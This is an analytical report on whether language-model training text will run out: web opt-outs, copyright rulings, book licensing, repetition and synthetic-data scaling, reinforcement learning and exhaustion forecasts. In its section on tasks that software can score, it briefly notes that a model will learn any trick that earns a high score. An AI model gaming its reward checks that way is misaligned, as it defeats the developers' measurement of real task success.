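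These figures overstate the loss to any single developer. In the largest sources of one collection, websites barred OpenAI's crawlers from 26 per cent of the tokens, Google's AI crawler from 10 per cent and Meta's from 4 per cent. Website owners often seem to block the developers they have heard of.

Far more websites restrict copying in their terms of service. Longpre and colleagues found that such terms cover 45 to 55 per cent of tokens. Most crawlers ignore them because a simple program cannot interpret legal prose. If courts enforced all of them, usable good text would fall from 102 trillion tokens to roughly 50 trillion.

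Longpre and colleagues also forecast that robots.txt restrictions would cover a further 2 to 4 per cent of tokens by April 2025. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) reports a loss in line with this forecast. Removing every website that had opted out by January 2025 from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational English web pages, cut its tokens by 8 per cent. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a Swiss open model, gives the same loss for English, from 4.9 trillion tokens to 4.5 trillion, and about 4 per cent for other languages. The two projects share data and several researchers, so the English figures shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

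Losing 8 per cent of the good text on the indexed web would remove about 8 trillion tokens. The Swiss developers removed older copies of pages whose websites had since opted out. But a developer that honours opt-outs only when it crawls can keep everything it collected earlier, so a new opt-out mainly cuts off future text.

Fan and colleagues then tested whether the loss matters by training models of 1.5 billion parameters with and without the refused pages. Average scores on ten general tests were almost identical, at 42.8 per cent without the pages and 42.5 with them. Also removing 1,158 news publishers cut the collection by about another 4 per cent and made little further difference, probably because other websites republish news. Each model trained on only 100 billion tokens, a small fraction of what was available, so the comparison shows the effect of changing the mixture of text rather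 than the effect of running short of it. Medicine was an exception. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave further training to models already trained without the refused pages, and leaving out the refused medical pages at that stage noticeably weakened the models' medical knowledge.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, sampled pages that Common Crawl had collected before 2024 and that later went into FineWeb-Edu. More than 20 per cent of the tokens came from websites that had blocked Common Crawl by August 2025. This is higher than the 8 per cent, but the sample included only the million most visited websites, which refuse crawlers more often than others. Among the thousand most visited, 25 per cent barred GPTBot, compared with 11 per cent of the full million. Among news outlets with a high rating for factual reporting,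 55 per cent did.

Few small websites have opted out of AI training. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) examined 3.4 million websites in five European national domains in October 2026, and found that only 0.7 per cent of German sites and 3.8 per cent of Czech sites had opted out. The survey counted websites rather than tokens, and a large newspaper has far more text than a small shop, so these percentages are a poor measure of how much text opt-outs remove.

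The supply of usable text could change suddenly. Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops, introduced an opt-out by default between August and September 2026. That decision accounts for 78 per cent of all Czech opt-outs, and without it the Czech rate would be 0.8 per cent. Lawenda found that settings active by default reach 60 to 95 per cent of a platform's sites, while those that owners must switch on reach at most 2 per cent. A forecaster who extends a smooth trend in refusals would miss such a change.

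Surveys of robots.txt also miss some refusals. Cloudflare, which carries over 16 per cent of internet traffic, can block crawlers inside its own network, and these blocks don't appear in the file. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) says Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers by default since July 2025, whereas Lawenda says it asks the owners of new domains whether to block them. The size of the effect depends on which account is right, since owners who are asked may not choose the default.

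In the European Union these signals have legal force. A 2019 directive allows anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for data mining, including AI training, unless the rightholder has opted out in a machine-readable form. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect such opt-outs. It is still unclear whether a platform's default setting counts as the rightholder's own decision.

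### What the courts have decided

American law has no comparable rule, and developers there rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Judges consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied and the effect on the market for the original. As The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) explains, no American court has settled how fair use applies to AI training in general.

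Two California judges ruled in favour of developers in June 2025. In a case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup found that training a language model on books and scanning printed books the company had bought were both fair use, but he did not excuse the copies Anthropic had downloaded from pirate websites. The company settled those claims for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. Mondaq's *Out Of The Shadow Library* (2026) stresses that the ruling does not protect developers from liability for acquiring copies unlawfully.

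Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, mainly because they had offered no meaningful evidence that the copying had harmed the market for their books. But he wrote that such copying will often be illegal and that companies will generally need to pay for it.

In September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to decide a case about AI training, and ruled against the developer. ROSS Intelligence had used 2,243 of Thomson Reuters' summaries of points of law to train a competing search tool. The tool returned passages from judgments and could not write new text, so Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* concludes that the main question about generative models is still open.

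The decision may matter more for its implications for payment. The court took into account harm to a developing market for licensing text as training data. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) points out that this is hard to reconcile with the California rulings, since Alsup held that authors have no right to such a market and Chhabria called it irrelevant. OpenAI asked a New York court in September 2026 to rule that its training was fair use. We would learn more about the supply of text for large models from a decision there than from the ROSS case.

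So far, these rulings have removed very little text. The summaries in the ROSS case contain a negligible amount, and the Anthropic settlement concerns how the company obtained its books. The larger risk is a ruling that developers need permission for everything they copy. Nobody has measured how much of the indexed web would remain, but two figures suggest it would be a small fraction.

*Apertus* cites the Common Pile, a collection of 8 terabytes of text that is free to use because it is in the public domain or openly licensed. At 4 bytes a token, that is about 2 trillion tokens, or 2 per cent of the good text on the indexed web.

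The other comes from the successor to the Swiss model. Its developers considered two rules for a collection of web pages with images. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), excluding websites that had opted out would remove about 2 per cent of the collection, while keeping only websites for which the developers held a robots.txt record would remove about 96 per cent. Most of the owners in that 96 per cent had probably never refused permission, but a developer that must prove permission would still lose their text.

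### Books and licences

Books are the most valuable text outside the web, but there are fewer of them than people tend to assume. In a sample of 301 books, Villalobos and colleagues found an average length of about 587,000 characters, or about 140,000 tokens. We can use this average to convert the book counts in the court cases and news reports into tokens.

The counts of pirated books come from Alsup's ruling, which the journalist Timothy B. Lee quotes in detail in *The first copyright ruling on generative AI training* (2025). The counts of purchased books come from TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (“AI companies are buying up old books in bulk”), a 2026 article that draws on court files and reporting by 404 Media. It describes how AI companies buy used books through ISBNdb, a book-database company, then cut off the spines, scan the pages and destroy the paper.

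| Collection | Books | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pirated copies downloaded by Anthropic | at least 7.2 million | 1 trillion |
| Works covered by the Anthropic settlement | about 500,000 | 70 billion |
| Books in a supplier's scanning proposal to Anthropic | 500,000 to 2 million | 70 to 280 billion |
| Largest single order offered by ISBNdb | 1 million | 140 billion |
| Every title in ISBNdb's catalogue | 111 million | 16 trillion |

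The pirated collections probably overlap, and the number of works in the settlement comes from dividing $1.5 billion by the reported $3,000 per work. Two million purchased books add about 0.3 per cent to the good text on the indexed web. Buying and scanning all 111 million titles would add about 15 per cent, if a company could find them.

Books may be more valuable than this suggests. ISBNdb advertises that books printed before 2022 cannot contain text from chatbots. A developer that wants more varied material might also prefer an obscure local history to another million web pages.

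Prices for permission vary widely. An executive at Packt, a technical publisher, described offers of about $10 a book for a permanent training licence, or about $70 per million tokens, and called them economically unattractive. At that rate, licensing all 102 trillion tokens of good web text would cost about $7 billion, which is less than OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2025. At the settlement's price of $3,000 a book, it would cost over $2 trillion. Neither total includes the cost of finding and negotiating with millions of owners. A requirement to pay might therefore leave most of the supply intact or make most of it unaffordable, depending on the price.

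Licensing deals seldom come with a published token count, so the amount of text they have added is unknown. They do make the supply differ between developers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, Le Monde and several other newspapers with licensing agreements allow OpenAI's crawlers but block those of its competitors. A deal can also give access without adding any training data. Lorica describes an academic publisher that lets AI research tools look up passages in selected books but doesn't license those books for training.

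### Private messages

The largest unused supply of human writing is probably in private messages. Meta's messaging services handled about 100 billion messages a day in 2020. Villalobos and colleagues assumed 4.5 tokens per message, which gives 165 trillion tokens a year and a total stock of more than 1,000 trillion. But the average message in their source has 5.66 words, or about seven tokens at 0.8 words per token, which would bring the yearly total closer to 260 trillion.

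E-mail might contribute about 625 trillion tokens a year, if one message in ten is unique and has 50 words. Social media posts that search engines can't reach add perhaps 760 trillion tokens in total, which is the average of estimates ranging from 140 trillion to 3,000 trillion.

Counting these tokens as part of the supply would be a mistake. People wrote them without expecting anyone to train a model on them, and training on them would be a serious breach of privacy that would probably face legal challenges. The text is also split among competing companies, so no single developer could use all of it, and short messages may be poor training material. Villalobos and colleagues exclude private text from their forecast because of the legal problems and the fragmentation. This seems right for a central estimate, but a company that owns a messaging service could have much more text than its competitors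 if the law allowed it to train on its users' messages.

### What developers have to disclose

Two laws now require developers to describe their training data. California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 2026, applies to generative AI systems available to people in the state, unless a federal law displaces it. Developers must publish a summary that covers the sources or owners of their datasets, when they collected the data, whether they bought or licensed any of it, and whether they used synthetic data. They must also give the number of data points, at least as a general range. The law doesn't require a count in tokens, and one data point might be a sentence or a book.

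The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's template, published in July 2025, providers report the amount of text in one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. GPT-4's estimated 13 trillion tokens, DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion and the 129 trillion for a compute-optimal 100× model all fall in the top range, so a forecaster couldn't use these answers to tell whether training sets are still growing.

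The template is more useful for questions about permission. Developers must list the websites that supplied the most text, generally the top 10 per cent of the domains they crawled. Anyone can compare this list with current robots.txt files to see how many of a model's main sources have since opted out. The Californian summaries may show whether developers are moving towards licensed and synthetic data, which would be an early sign of scarcity. The technical reports of open-weight developers are still much better evidence of the size of training sets than anything either law provides.

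### The shortage of Chinese text

Chinese developers face a shortage because much Chinese writing was never on the open web, whereas American developers may lose access to text that is already there. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3 per cent of web content, compared with 49 per cent for English. Much Chinese writing is on platforms such as WeChat and Douyin, which don't share their data with outside developers.

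The 1.3 per cent figure probably exaggerates the shortage, because it comes from W3Techs, which counts websites and not the text on them. Mandarin accounts for 12.7 per cent of the documents in FineWeb-2, a large collection of non-English web pages, according to *Apertus*. That is more than Spanish or Japanese, which are both well ahead of Chinese in the W3Techs count. If 55 per cent of the web is not in English, as in Common Crawl, about 7 per cent of the web is in Mandarin.

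The two percentages imply that the 102 trillion tokens of good text include either 1.3 trillion or 7 trillion tokens of Chinese. Both figures are well below the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model in 2024. TMTPost concludes that high-quality Chinese text on that scale doesn't exist, and reports that developers fill the gap with machine translation and synthetic data. They can also train on English and other languages, so the shortage limits a model's proficiency in Chinese more than it limits the size of the training set.

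The Chinese government is trying to increase the supply of training data. In June 2026 the National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated national training datasets by 2028, in fields that include manufacturing, energy, healthcare, finance and agriculture. This specialised data may be more useful for industrial applications than for pretraining a general model, and its size in tokens is unknown. The plan also doesn't remove the problem of permission, since Chinese publishers have begun to add bans on AI training to their works.

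## Making limited data go further

A developer who cannot get more text can train on the same text several times, select it more carefully, have models rewrite it, or train on tasks that software can score. The evidence is strongest for repetition. A forecaster can safely assume that four passes through good text are as useful as one pass through three to four times as much text. Researchers have reported further gains from other methods, but mostly in experiments on a few hundred million tokens, whereas leading models train on tens of trillions.

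### Repeating the text

The standard measurement comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, ranging from 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens in total. They trained some of the models on the same text hundreds of times.

They assumed that each repeat teaches the model a fixed fraction less than the one before. The values of successive passes then form a geometric series, which the researchers approximated with an exponential:

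D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats after the first pass, so four passes give R = 3. D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect. The constant R* describes how slowly repeated text loses its value. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted it at about 15.4, so each repeat is worth roughly 6 per cent less than the previous one.

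For four passes, the formula gives

D′/U = 1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4)) ≈ 3.7

For 16 passes, R is 15 and the data is worth about 10.6 times as much as in a single pass. No number of passes can raise this multiple above 16.4. Four passes through the 102 trillion tokens of good web text would therefore be worth about 380 trillion fresh tokens, and 16 passes about 1,080 trillion.

A direct comparison supports the figure for four passes. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens. The figure for 16 passes depends much more on the formula, and therefore on R*.

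*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) refits the constant R* to both the original runs and new ones. The new runs used two strengths of weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training and so discourages a model from memorising its text. The table shows what each value of R* implies.

| Fit | R* | Value of 4 passes | Value of 16 passes |
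|---|---|---|---|
| Original runs, published value | 15.4 | 3.7 | 10.6 |
| Original runs, no correction for oversized models | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Original runs, refitted in 2026 | 24 to 39 | 3.8 to 3.9 | 12 to 13 |
| New runs, standard weight decay | 7.8 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| New runs, strong weight decay | 14 | 3.7 | 10.2 |

The second row comes from an alternative that Muennighoff and colleagues tried on the same 182 runs. It fits those runs almost as well as the published version, so the constant of 15.4 is much less certain than its decimal place suggests. The uncertainty hardly matters for four passes, which are worth between 2.9 and 3.9 in every row, but the value of 16 passes varies more than threefold between rows.

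The formula has another weakness. It assumes that extra passes may become useless but never do harm, and Muennighoff and colleagues left out runs that had clearly got worse. Lovelace and colleagues found that heavy repetition does make models worse, especially large models with little text. They returned to the ordinary loss formula, counted repeated tokens as if they were fresh, and added a penalty:

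penalty = P × R × N/U

N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. On the paper's own runs with more than one pass, this formula explained 95 per cent of the variation in loss, compared with 58 per cent for the older formula. Suppose a developer keeps the model and the total number of tokens processed the same, but replaces four passes with 16 passes through a quarter as much text. R rises fivefold and N/U fourfold, so the penalty is 20 times as large.

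The penalty also affects how large the model should be. Muennighoff and colleagues advised developers who are short of text to train smaller models for more passes. Lovelace and colleagues traced that advice to loss coefficients taken from another team's experiments, and the advice reversed when they refitted the coefficients to Muennighoff's own runs. They then used 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP to test the older law's recommendation of 950 million parameters and seven passes against their own law's 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Their law gave clearly better predictions.

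Apart from a few tests of the recommendations, the new runs used models with no more than a billion parameters, and Lovelace and colleagues say they cannot confirm that their exponents hold for leading models. The penalty should be milder for an overtrained model, which has few parameters for each token. It is unclear whether the inactive parameters in a mixture of experts count.

A multiplier of 3 to 4 is therefore easy to defend. A multiplier of 5, the top of Villalobos and colleagues' range, would take about 5.6 passes over the data with the published constant and 6.6 with the lowest constant from the new runs. That is plausible, but at the 16 passes some forecasts depend on, the two formulas give different answers about whether more repetition helps.

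### Spending more compute on the same text

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how good a model a developer could train with unlimited compute but a fixed amount of text, using 200 million tokens of web text. Their baseline already repeated the data, with the number of passes and the model size both tuned for the best result, so any gain over it comes on top of the gain from repetition.

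The baseline eventually overfitted, so adding either parameters or passes over the data made it worse. Much stronger weight decay, up to about 30 times the usual setting, fixed this. With it, the largest single model, at 1.4 billion parameters, did as well as the baseline would have done with 2.09 times the text.

Training several models separately and averaging their predictions, a method called ensembling, helped further. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models matched what the baseline would achieve with 3.75 times as much text. Kim and colleagues also extrapolated to an infinite number of infinitely large models, a limit no developer can reach, and estimated that the baseline would need 5.17 times as much text to match it.

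Running an ensemble takes a lot of computation, because every member has to process each request. Kim and colleagues reduced this computation by training one small model on the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight. The small model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement.

The approach also worked on a model that someone else had already pretrained. Training an ensemble of such models on several passes through 4 billion tokens of mathematical text worked better than one standard pass through 73 billion. This is probably closer to how developers will first use these methods, since specialised text is often scarce even when general text is not.

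Compute is the obstacle for pretraining. The 1.4-billion-parameter model was 140 times as large as the 20:1 rule recommends for 200 million tokens, and it made eight passes over them, so training it took about 1,100 times the usual compute. The ensemble needed five such models. A single compute-optimal pass through all 102 trillion good tokens would take about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Multiplying that by about 1,100 gives 3.5 × 10^30 FLOP, or about 175,000 times GPT-4's training compute.

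The experiments are also tiny. Kim and colleagues repeated some of them with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar gains, but DeepSeek-V4's training set is 20,000 times larger. Their largest model had seven parameters for every unique token. A leading model has far fewer parameters than tokens, so it overfits less and has less to gain from methods that reduce overfitting.

Studies in 2026 have improved the training methods without changing this picture. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, hid random words in a second copy of each passage so that the model could not rely on memorising exact sequences. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. The gain was larger for larger models, which is encouraging, but the largest had 1.4 billion parameters and none was trained on more than 400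 million tokens of text. Processing the second copy also increases the compute needed for each step.

In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) studied batch size, the amount of text a model processes before it updates its parameters. Developers normally use large batches because they can divide the work among many chips. With repeated text, smaller batches did better, probably because the noisier updates make memorising harder. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a billion unique tokens, tuning the batch size raised the number of useful passes from 8 to 20. Repacking the documents into new sequences for every pass and changing how the model represents words raised it to 32.

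Smaller batches mean more updates, and each update has to wait for the one before. Min extrapolated the results to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens. The model would come close to its best possible loss after about 214 passes through the data, which would take 22.6 years on 6,144 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In Min's projection, dividing the model among eight times as many chips would make training about 3.75 times faster, reducing it to about six years. Dividing it further would not help, so any more speed would require a larger batch size, which makes the result worse.

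Min calls the example illustrative because it goes far beyond the models in the experiments, but it shows that time could limit training more than compute does. A six-month training run would complete only about five passes at the original pace, or about 18 with the extra chips.

### Choosing better text

Better data selection has been one of the main sources of progress in pretraining. Developers once relied on simple rules, such as taking pages that enough Reddit users had recommended. They now train separate models to predict which pages will improve a language model.

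An experiment from September 2026 compared how much better text and better model design improve compute efficiency. It combined seven publicly known model recipes, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025, with seven public text collections from the same years. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, newer recipes improved compute efficiency by a factor of 3.7 and newer text by a factor of 12.0, so a developer using the 2025 text could reach a given test score with a twelfth of the compute needed with the 2019 text. The two gains were mostly independent.

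These numbers may not apply to large models, because the compute budget was about one two-millionth of GPT-4's training compute. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, so it may benefit from strict selection far more than a large one does. Many advances in model design matter mainly because they keep very large training runs stable, a benefit that small experiments cannot measure. The scores also came from ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions in English. The Pile, one of the more varied collections, did worse than the much smaller one from 2019, perhaps because its medical papers, patents and computer code were of little use on such tests.

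Strict filtering leaves less text, so the developer must repeat it more often. Min cites an experiment in which several passes through filtered text beat training on a collection ten times larger, provided that the developer tuned the weight decay. This result may not hold if filtering is so strict that the model needs dozens of passes.

A forecast of when text runs out should not count the twelvefold gain from better data selection as extra text. Most of the collections in the experiment are different subsets of Common Crawl, so better selection produced more capable models without adding to the supply of text. The estimate of 102 trillion good tokens already assumes that developers keep only the best fifth of the web.

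Adding other material, by contrast, increases the supply. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing computer code with English text could double the effective number of tokens, even when they tested the model only on ordinary language. But most developers already include a lot of code, so little of this gain is left.

### Text written by models

Developers can use models to generate as many tokens as they are willing to pay for, but it is much harder to tell how many tokens of human writing this synthetic text replaces.

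The best-known worry is model collapse, in which models get progressively worse as they learn from text written by earlier models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) explains it mainly as a sampling problem. Suppose a phrase appears once in every million sentences. A sample of a million sentences has about a 37 per cent chance of not containing it. A model that learns only from a sample without the phrase will probably never produce it, so the next model cannot learn it either. Unusual material disappears first, and after enough generations the output has little variety.

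Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this with a model of 125 million parameters. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement for the whole dataset, and trained the next model on that. By the fifth generation, the model responded to a passage about medieval church towers with text about something translated into more than 100 languages. But when the researchers kept a random 10 per cent of the original articles in each generation, performance declined only slightly.

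Developers keep their old text, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of training each new generation of models. One replaces the existing data with text generated by the previous model, and the other adds that text to everything collected so far. In tests on language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, the error rose steadily when the data was replaced but stayed flat or fell when it accumulated.

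They also proved a version of this result for linear models, the simplest kind of statistical model. If each generation's output replaces the earlier data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulates, each generation's output is a smaller share of the total, so its mistakes matter less. The added error shrinks as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which keeps the total below about 1.64 times the error added by the first generation.

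This rebuts the claim that collapse is inevitable, but it does not show that synthetic text is as good as human text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories, so even the "real" data in the experiment was synthetic and unusually uniform. For one type of image model, the error still rose slowly when data accumulated. *Position* (2025), a paper on what researchers mean by model collapse, adds that accumulation can prevent runaway error even as the share of human data falls towards zero. Even with limited error, a model could still be worse than one trained on fresh human writing.

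Zhu, Cheng and colleagues found in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (2024) that models did worse as the proportion of synthetic text in their pretraining data rose. The synthetic text was less varied and overused certain phrases. A developer who still has fresh human text should generally prefer it.

When developers run out of fresh text, they can train on the old text again or use synthetic text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) compared these options in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, using 200 million tokens of web text and a model with 300 million parameters. They had another model rewrite each page as an encyclopaedia article, up to 32 times, and mixed the results with the original pages. With 32 versions of each page, the model trained on this mix did as well as a carefully tuned baseline would have with 1.48 times as much human text.

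The order of the text mattered too. Joining all the versions of a page into one long document raised the gain to 1.64. Inserting generated explanations of how each part of a page leads to the next raised it to 1.80. The gains from these long documents also showed less sign of levelling off as the amount of generated text grew.

The 32 rewritten versions contain about 18 times as many tokens as the original page but produce a gain of only 48 per cent. Adding synthetic tokens to the data supply one for one would therefore greatly overstate their value.

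Some of the improvement may have come from knowledge that was not in the pages but was added by the model that rewrote them, Llama 3.1 8B. It belongs to a family trained on 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many as the experiment allowed. A leading developer has no access to a model trained on more data than its own. Kim and colleagues argue that added knowledge does not explain all of the improvement, and their earlier work gives some support. In that work, they trained a model on a mixture of 200 million real tokens and text generated by another model of the same size, which had been trained only on those same tokens. The new model did better than the one that had generated the text.

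Rewriting does at least seem to take little compute. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that a rewriting model needs about a billion parameters. One with 270 million was too small, and those with 12 or 27 billion brought too little improvement to justify the extra compute. This held for models of between 500 million and 6.2 billion parameters trained on the rewritten text.

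Arcee AI's Trinity Large shows that the method works at commercial scale. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), about 6.5 trillion of its synthetic training tokens were rewritten web text, and most of the rest were computer code and text in other languages. A one-billion-parameter model could write 6.5 trillion tokens with about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. Arcee evidently thought the synthetic text was worth having, but a forecaster cannot infer from the amount of synthetic text how much human text it replaced.

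Synthetic data with no basis in human writing has done much worse. *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) tested a proposal to train models first on abstract patterns, such as correctly matched brackets or grids of symbols that change according to fixed rules. At equal compute, this never beat training only on natural text, even with just 100 million tokens of text that had to be repeated. When the abstract training was added on top of the normal compute budget, it helped with 50 or 100 million tokens of natural text, but not with a billion. Models also forgot much of what they had learned from the patterns once they began training on language.

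### Combining the multipliers

The table compares the gains with the size of the experiments that produced them. The last column is a judgement about what a forecaster can apply to the 102 trillion tokens of good text.

| Method | Measured gain | Unique text in the experiment | Multiplier for a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four passes | 3.7 | 44 billion tokens | 3 to 4 |
| Stronger weight decay, one model | 2.1 | 200 million tokens | 1 to 1.5 |
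| Ensemble of five models | 3.75 | 200 million tokens | 1 |
| Better selection | none in quantity | not applicable | 1 |
| Rewritten text | 1.5 to 1.8 | 200 million tokens | 1 to 1.5 |

The lower values give a combined multiplier of 3, for an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, and the higher values give 9, or about 900 trillion. The higher estimate is generous because weight decay and rewritten text both work partly by reducing overfitting, so their benefits may overlap. A central multiplier of 4 gives about 400 trillion tokens, the same as in Villalobos and colleagues' full paper, and leaves a little room for the newer methods.

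The need for text grows with the square root of compute, so 900 trillion tokens can support nine times as much compute as 300 trillion. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the extra text allows only about 1.4 more years of growth.

### Tasks that software can score

Reinforcement learning avoids the shortage of text by training a model on the results of its own attempts. A developer gives the model a problem, such as a math question or a bug in a program, and the model tries to solve it several times. Software then checks each answer or runs the corrected program. Training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

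The model writes all the text in these attempts, and the new information comes from the score. No person has to write out a correct solution, or even know one, as long as a program can check whether a solution is correct. A model can learn this way to solve problems that its training text never explained. But it has to succeed sometimes, because if all 16 attempts at a problem fail, the scores give no reason to prefer one attempt over another. The same is true if all 16 succeed.

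Developers therefore need a constant supply of tasks at the right level of difficulty, and the tasks have to get harder as models improve. Each task needs a problem, a program to check the model's work and often a simulated workplace with files, software and websites for the model to use. The checking program also needs testing, because a model will learn any trick that earns a high score. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year. If each task cost $1,000, that would pay for a million tasks.

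The attempts use few tokens by comparison. If a model makes 16 attempts at each of a million tasks and writes 30,000 tokens per attempt, the total is 480 billion tokens, or about 1.5 per cent of DeepSeek-V4's pretraining set. Repeating the tasks, or setting tasks that take days, would raise the total quickly.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that this kind of training scales poorly. Pretraining gives a model something to learn from at every token, while a pass or fail gives it at most one bit of information for a whole attempt, which may run to tens of thousands of tokens. Very hard tasks yield even less. If a model succeeds once in 100 attempts, each result carries only about 0.08 bits on average.

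Ord's other argument, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), is based on charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first model trained mainly in this way to reason at length. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improved the model's score on a mathematics competition only about half as much as letting it think ten times longer. Ord estimates from this that it would take a million times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from one whole-number step in the GPT series, which took about 100 times more pretraining compute.

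On this view, the early gains took little extra compute only because developers had been using so little for reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning takes 1 per cent of training compute, increasing it tenfold raises the total by 9 per cent, but if it takes half, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

Bits are a poor measure of what a model learns, even though the arithmetic about information is right. The single bit from a test records whether an answer is correct, while many of the bits in pretraining reflect choices of wording that don't affect correctness. Developers can also score parts of a task separately and use successful attempts as ordinary training text for later models, so those models don't have to rediscover the solutions.

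Results since 2024 have been better than Ord's argument suggests. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, released in January 2025, improved from about 16 to 71 per cent on a mathematics competition through reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to copy. Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 suggests that new post-training methods more than made up for GPT-5's smaller training run. Developers have continued to get large improvements from reinforcement learning since Ord wrote, particularly in programming and mathematics.

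Much of the improvement may come from better tasks and methods instead of more compute, so this evidence does not refute the claim about rising cost. The charts for o1 cannot settle the question either, because they cover one early model and one test, and a percentage score has to level off as it approaches 100. Ord's argument is probably strongest for work that takes a long time and is hard to check, such as running a company, where each attempt is expensive and no program can reliably score the result.

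Reinforcement learning reduces the amount of text a model needs, because compute used for scored tasks is not available for pretraining. It should therefore not be counted as another multiplier on the stock of text. A compute-optimal 100× model needs 129 trillion tokens if pretraining takes nearly all of its compute. If reinforcement learning takes half, the model needs about 91 trillion, a reduction by a factor of √2. If reinforcement learning takes nine-tenths, the model needs about 41 trillion, the same as a 10× model that uses all of its compute for pretraining.

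## Turning need and supply into a date

In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues forecast that the largest training set would equal the effective stock of text in 2028, with an 80 per cent interval from 2026 to 2032. Training sets disclosed since then have been smaller than forecast, and repeating the exercise in late 2026 gives a date nearer 2029. That date is weak evidence about when AI progress as a whole might slow, because developers now improve their models in several ways that need little new text.

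### How the 2024 forecast works

The forecast combines two estimates of how large training sets will be in each future year. The first extends the past trend, in which the largest language training sets grew by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 2.4. The second converts projected training compute into tokens at the compute-optimal ratio.

Villalobos and colleagues gave each input a range instead of a single value, so each method produces a spread of possible exhaustion dates. They weighted the two methods equally and merged the results. The median date is 2028, with about a one-in-ten chance that the data runs out before 2026 and the same chance that it runs out after 2032. By the compute-based method, the stock of data is enough for a compute-optimal training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a thousand times their rounded figure for GPT-4.

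Averaging the two methods helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Training sets grew largely because compute grew, so a slowdown in compute would make both estimates too early. The estimates can also be far apart. In the 2022 version of the study, the median date for using up ordinary web text was 2032 by the historical trend and 2040 by the compute projection. The estimates are much closer today, because compute that grows fivefold a year implies training sets that grow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, a year.

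Overtraining brings the date forward. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that the stock would last until 2027 if developers overtrained their models fivefold, and only until 2025 if they overtrained them a hundredfold. The data needed grows with the square root of the overtraining factor. Fivefold overtraining therefore multiplies it by 2.2, roughly one year's growth, and hundredfold overtraining multiplies it by ten, which takes 2.6 years of growth.

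### A simple version

A forecaster can reproduce most of this with one equation. Llama 3, released in April 2024, had a training set of 15 trillion tokens. If the largest sets grow 2.4-fold a year from there, the number of years until they reach a stock of S trillion tokens is

t = log(S/15) / log(2.4)

For the central stock of 300 trillion tokens, S/15 is 20 and t is 3.4 years, which gives autumn 2027. A stock of 100 trillion lasts 2.2 years, until mid-2026, and one of 1,000 trillion lasts 4.8 years, until early 2029. Since 100 trillion tokens is also roughly the amount of good text on the indexed web before any repetition, on this path the largest developers would have to start repeating nearly all their data in 2026.

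The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Input | Central value | Earlier case | Later case | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of training sets | 2.4× | 3.7× → mid-2026 | 1.7× → end of 2029 | 3.4 years |
| Effective stock | 300 trillion | 100 trillion → mid-2026 | 1,000 trillion → early 2029 | 2.6 years |
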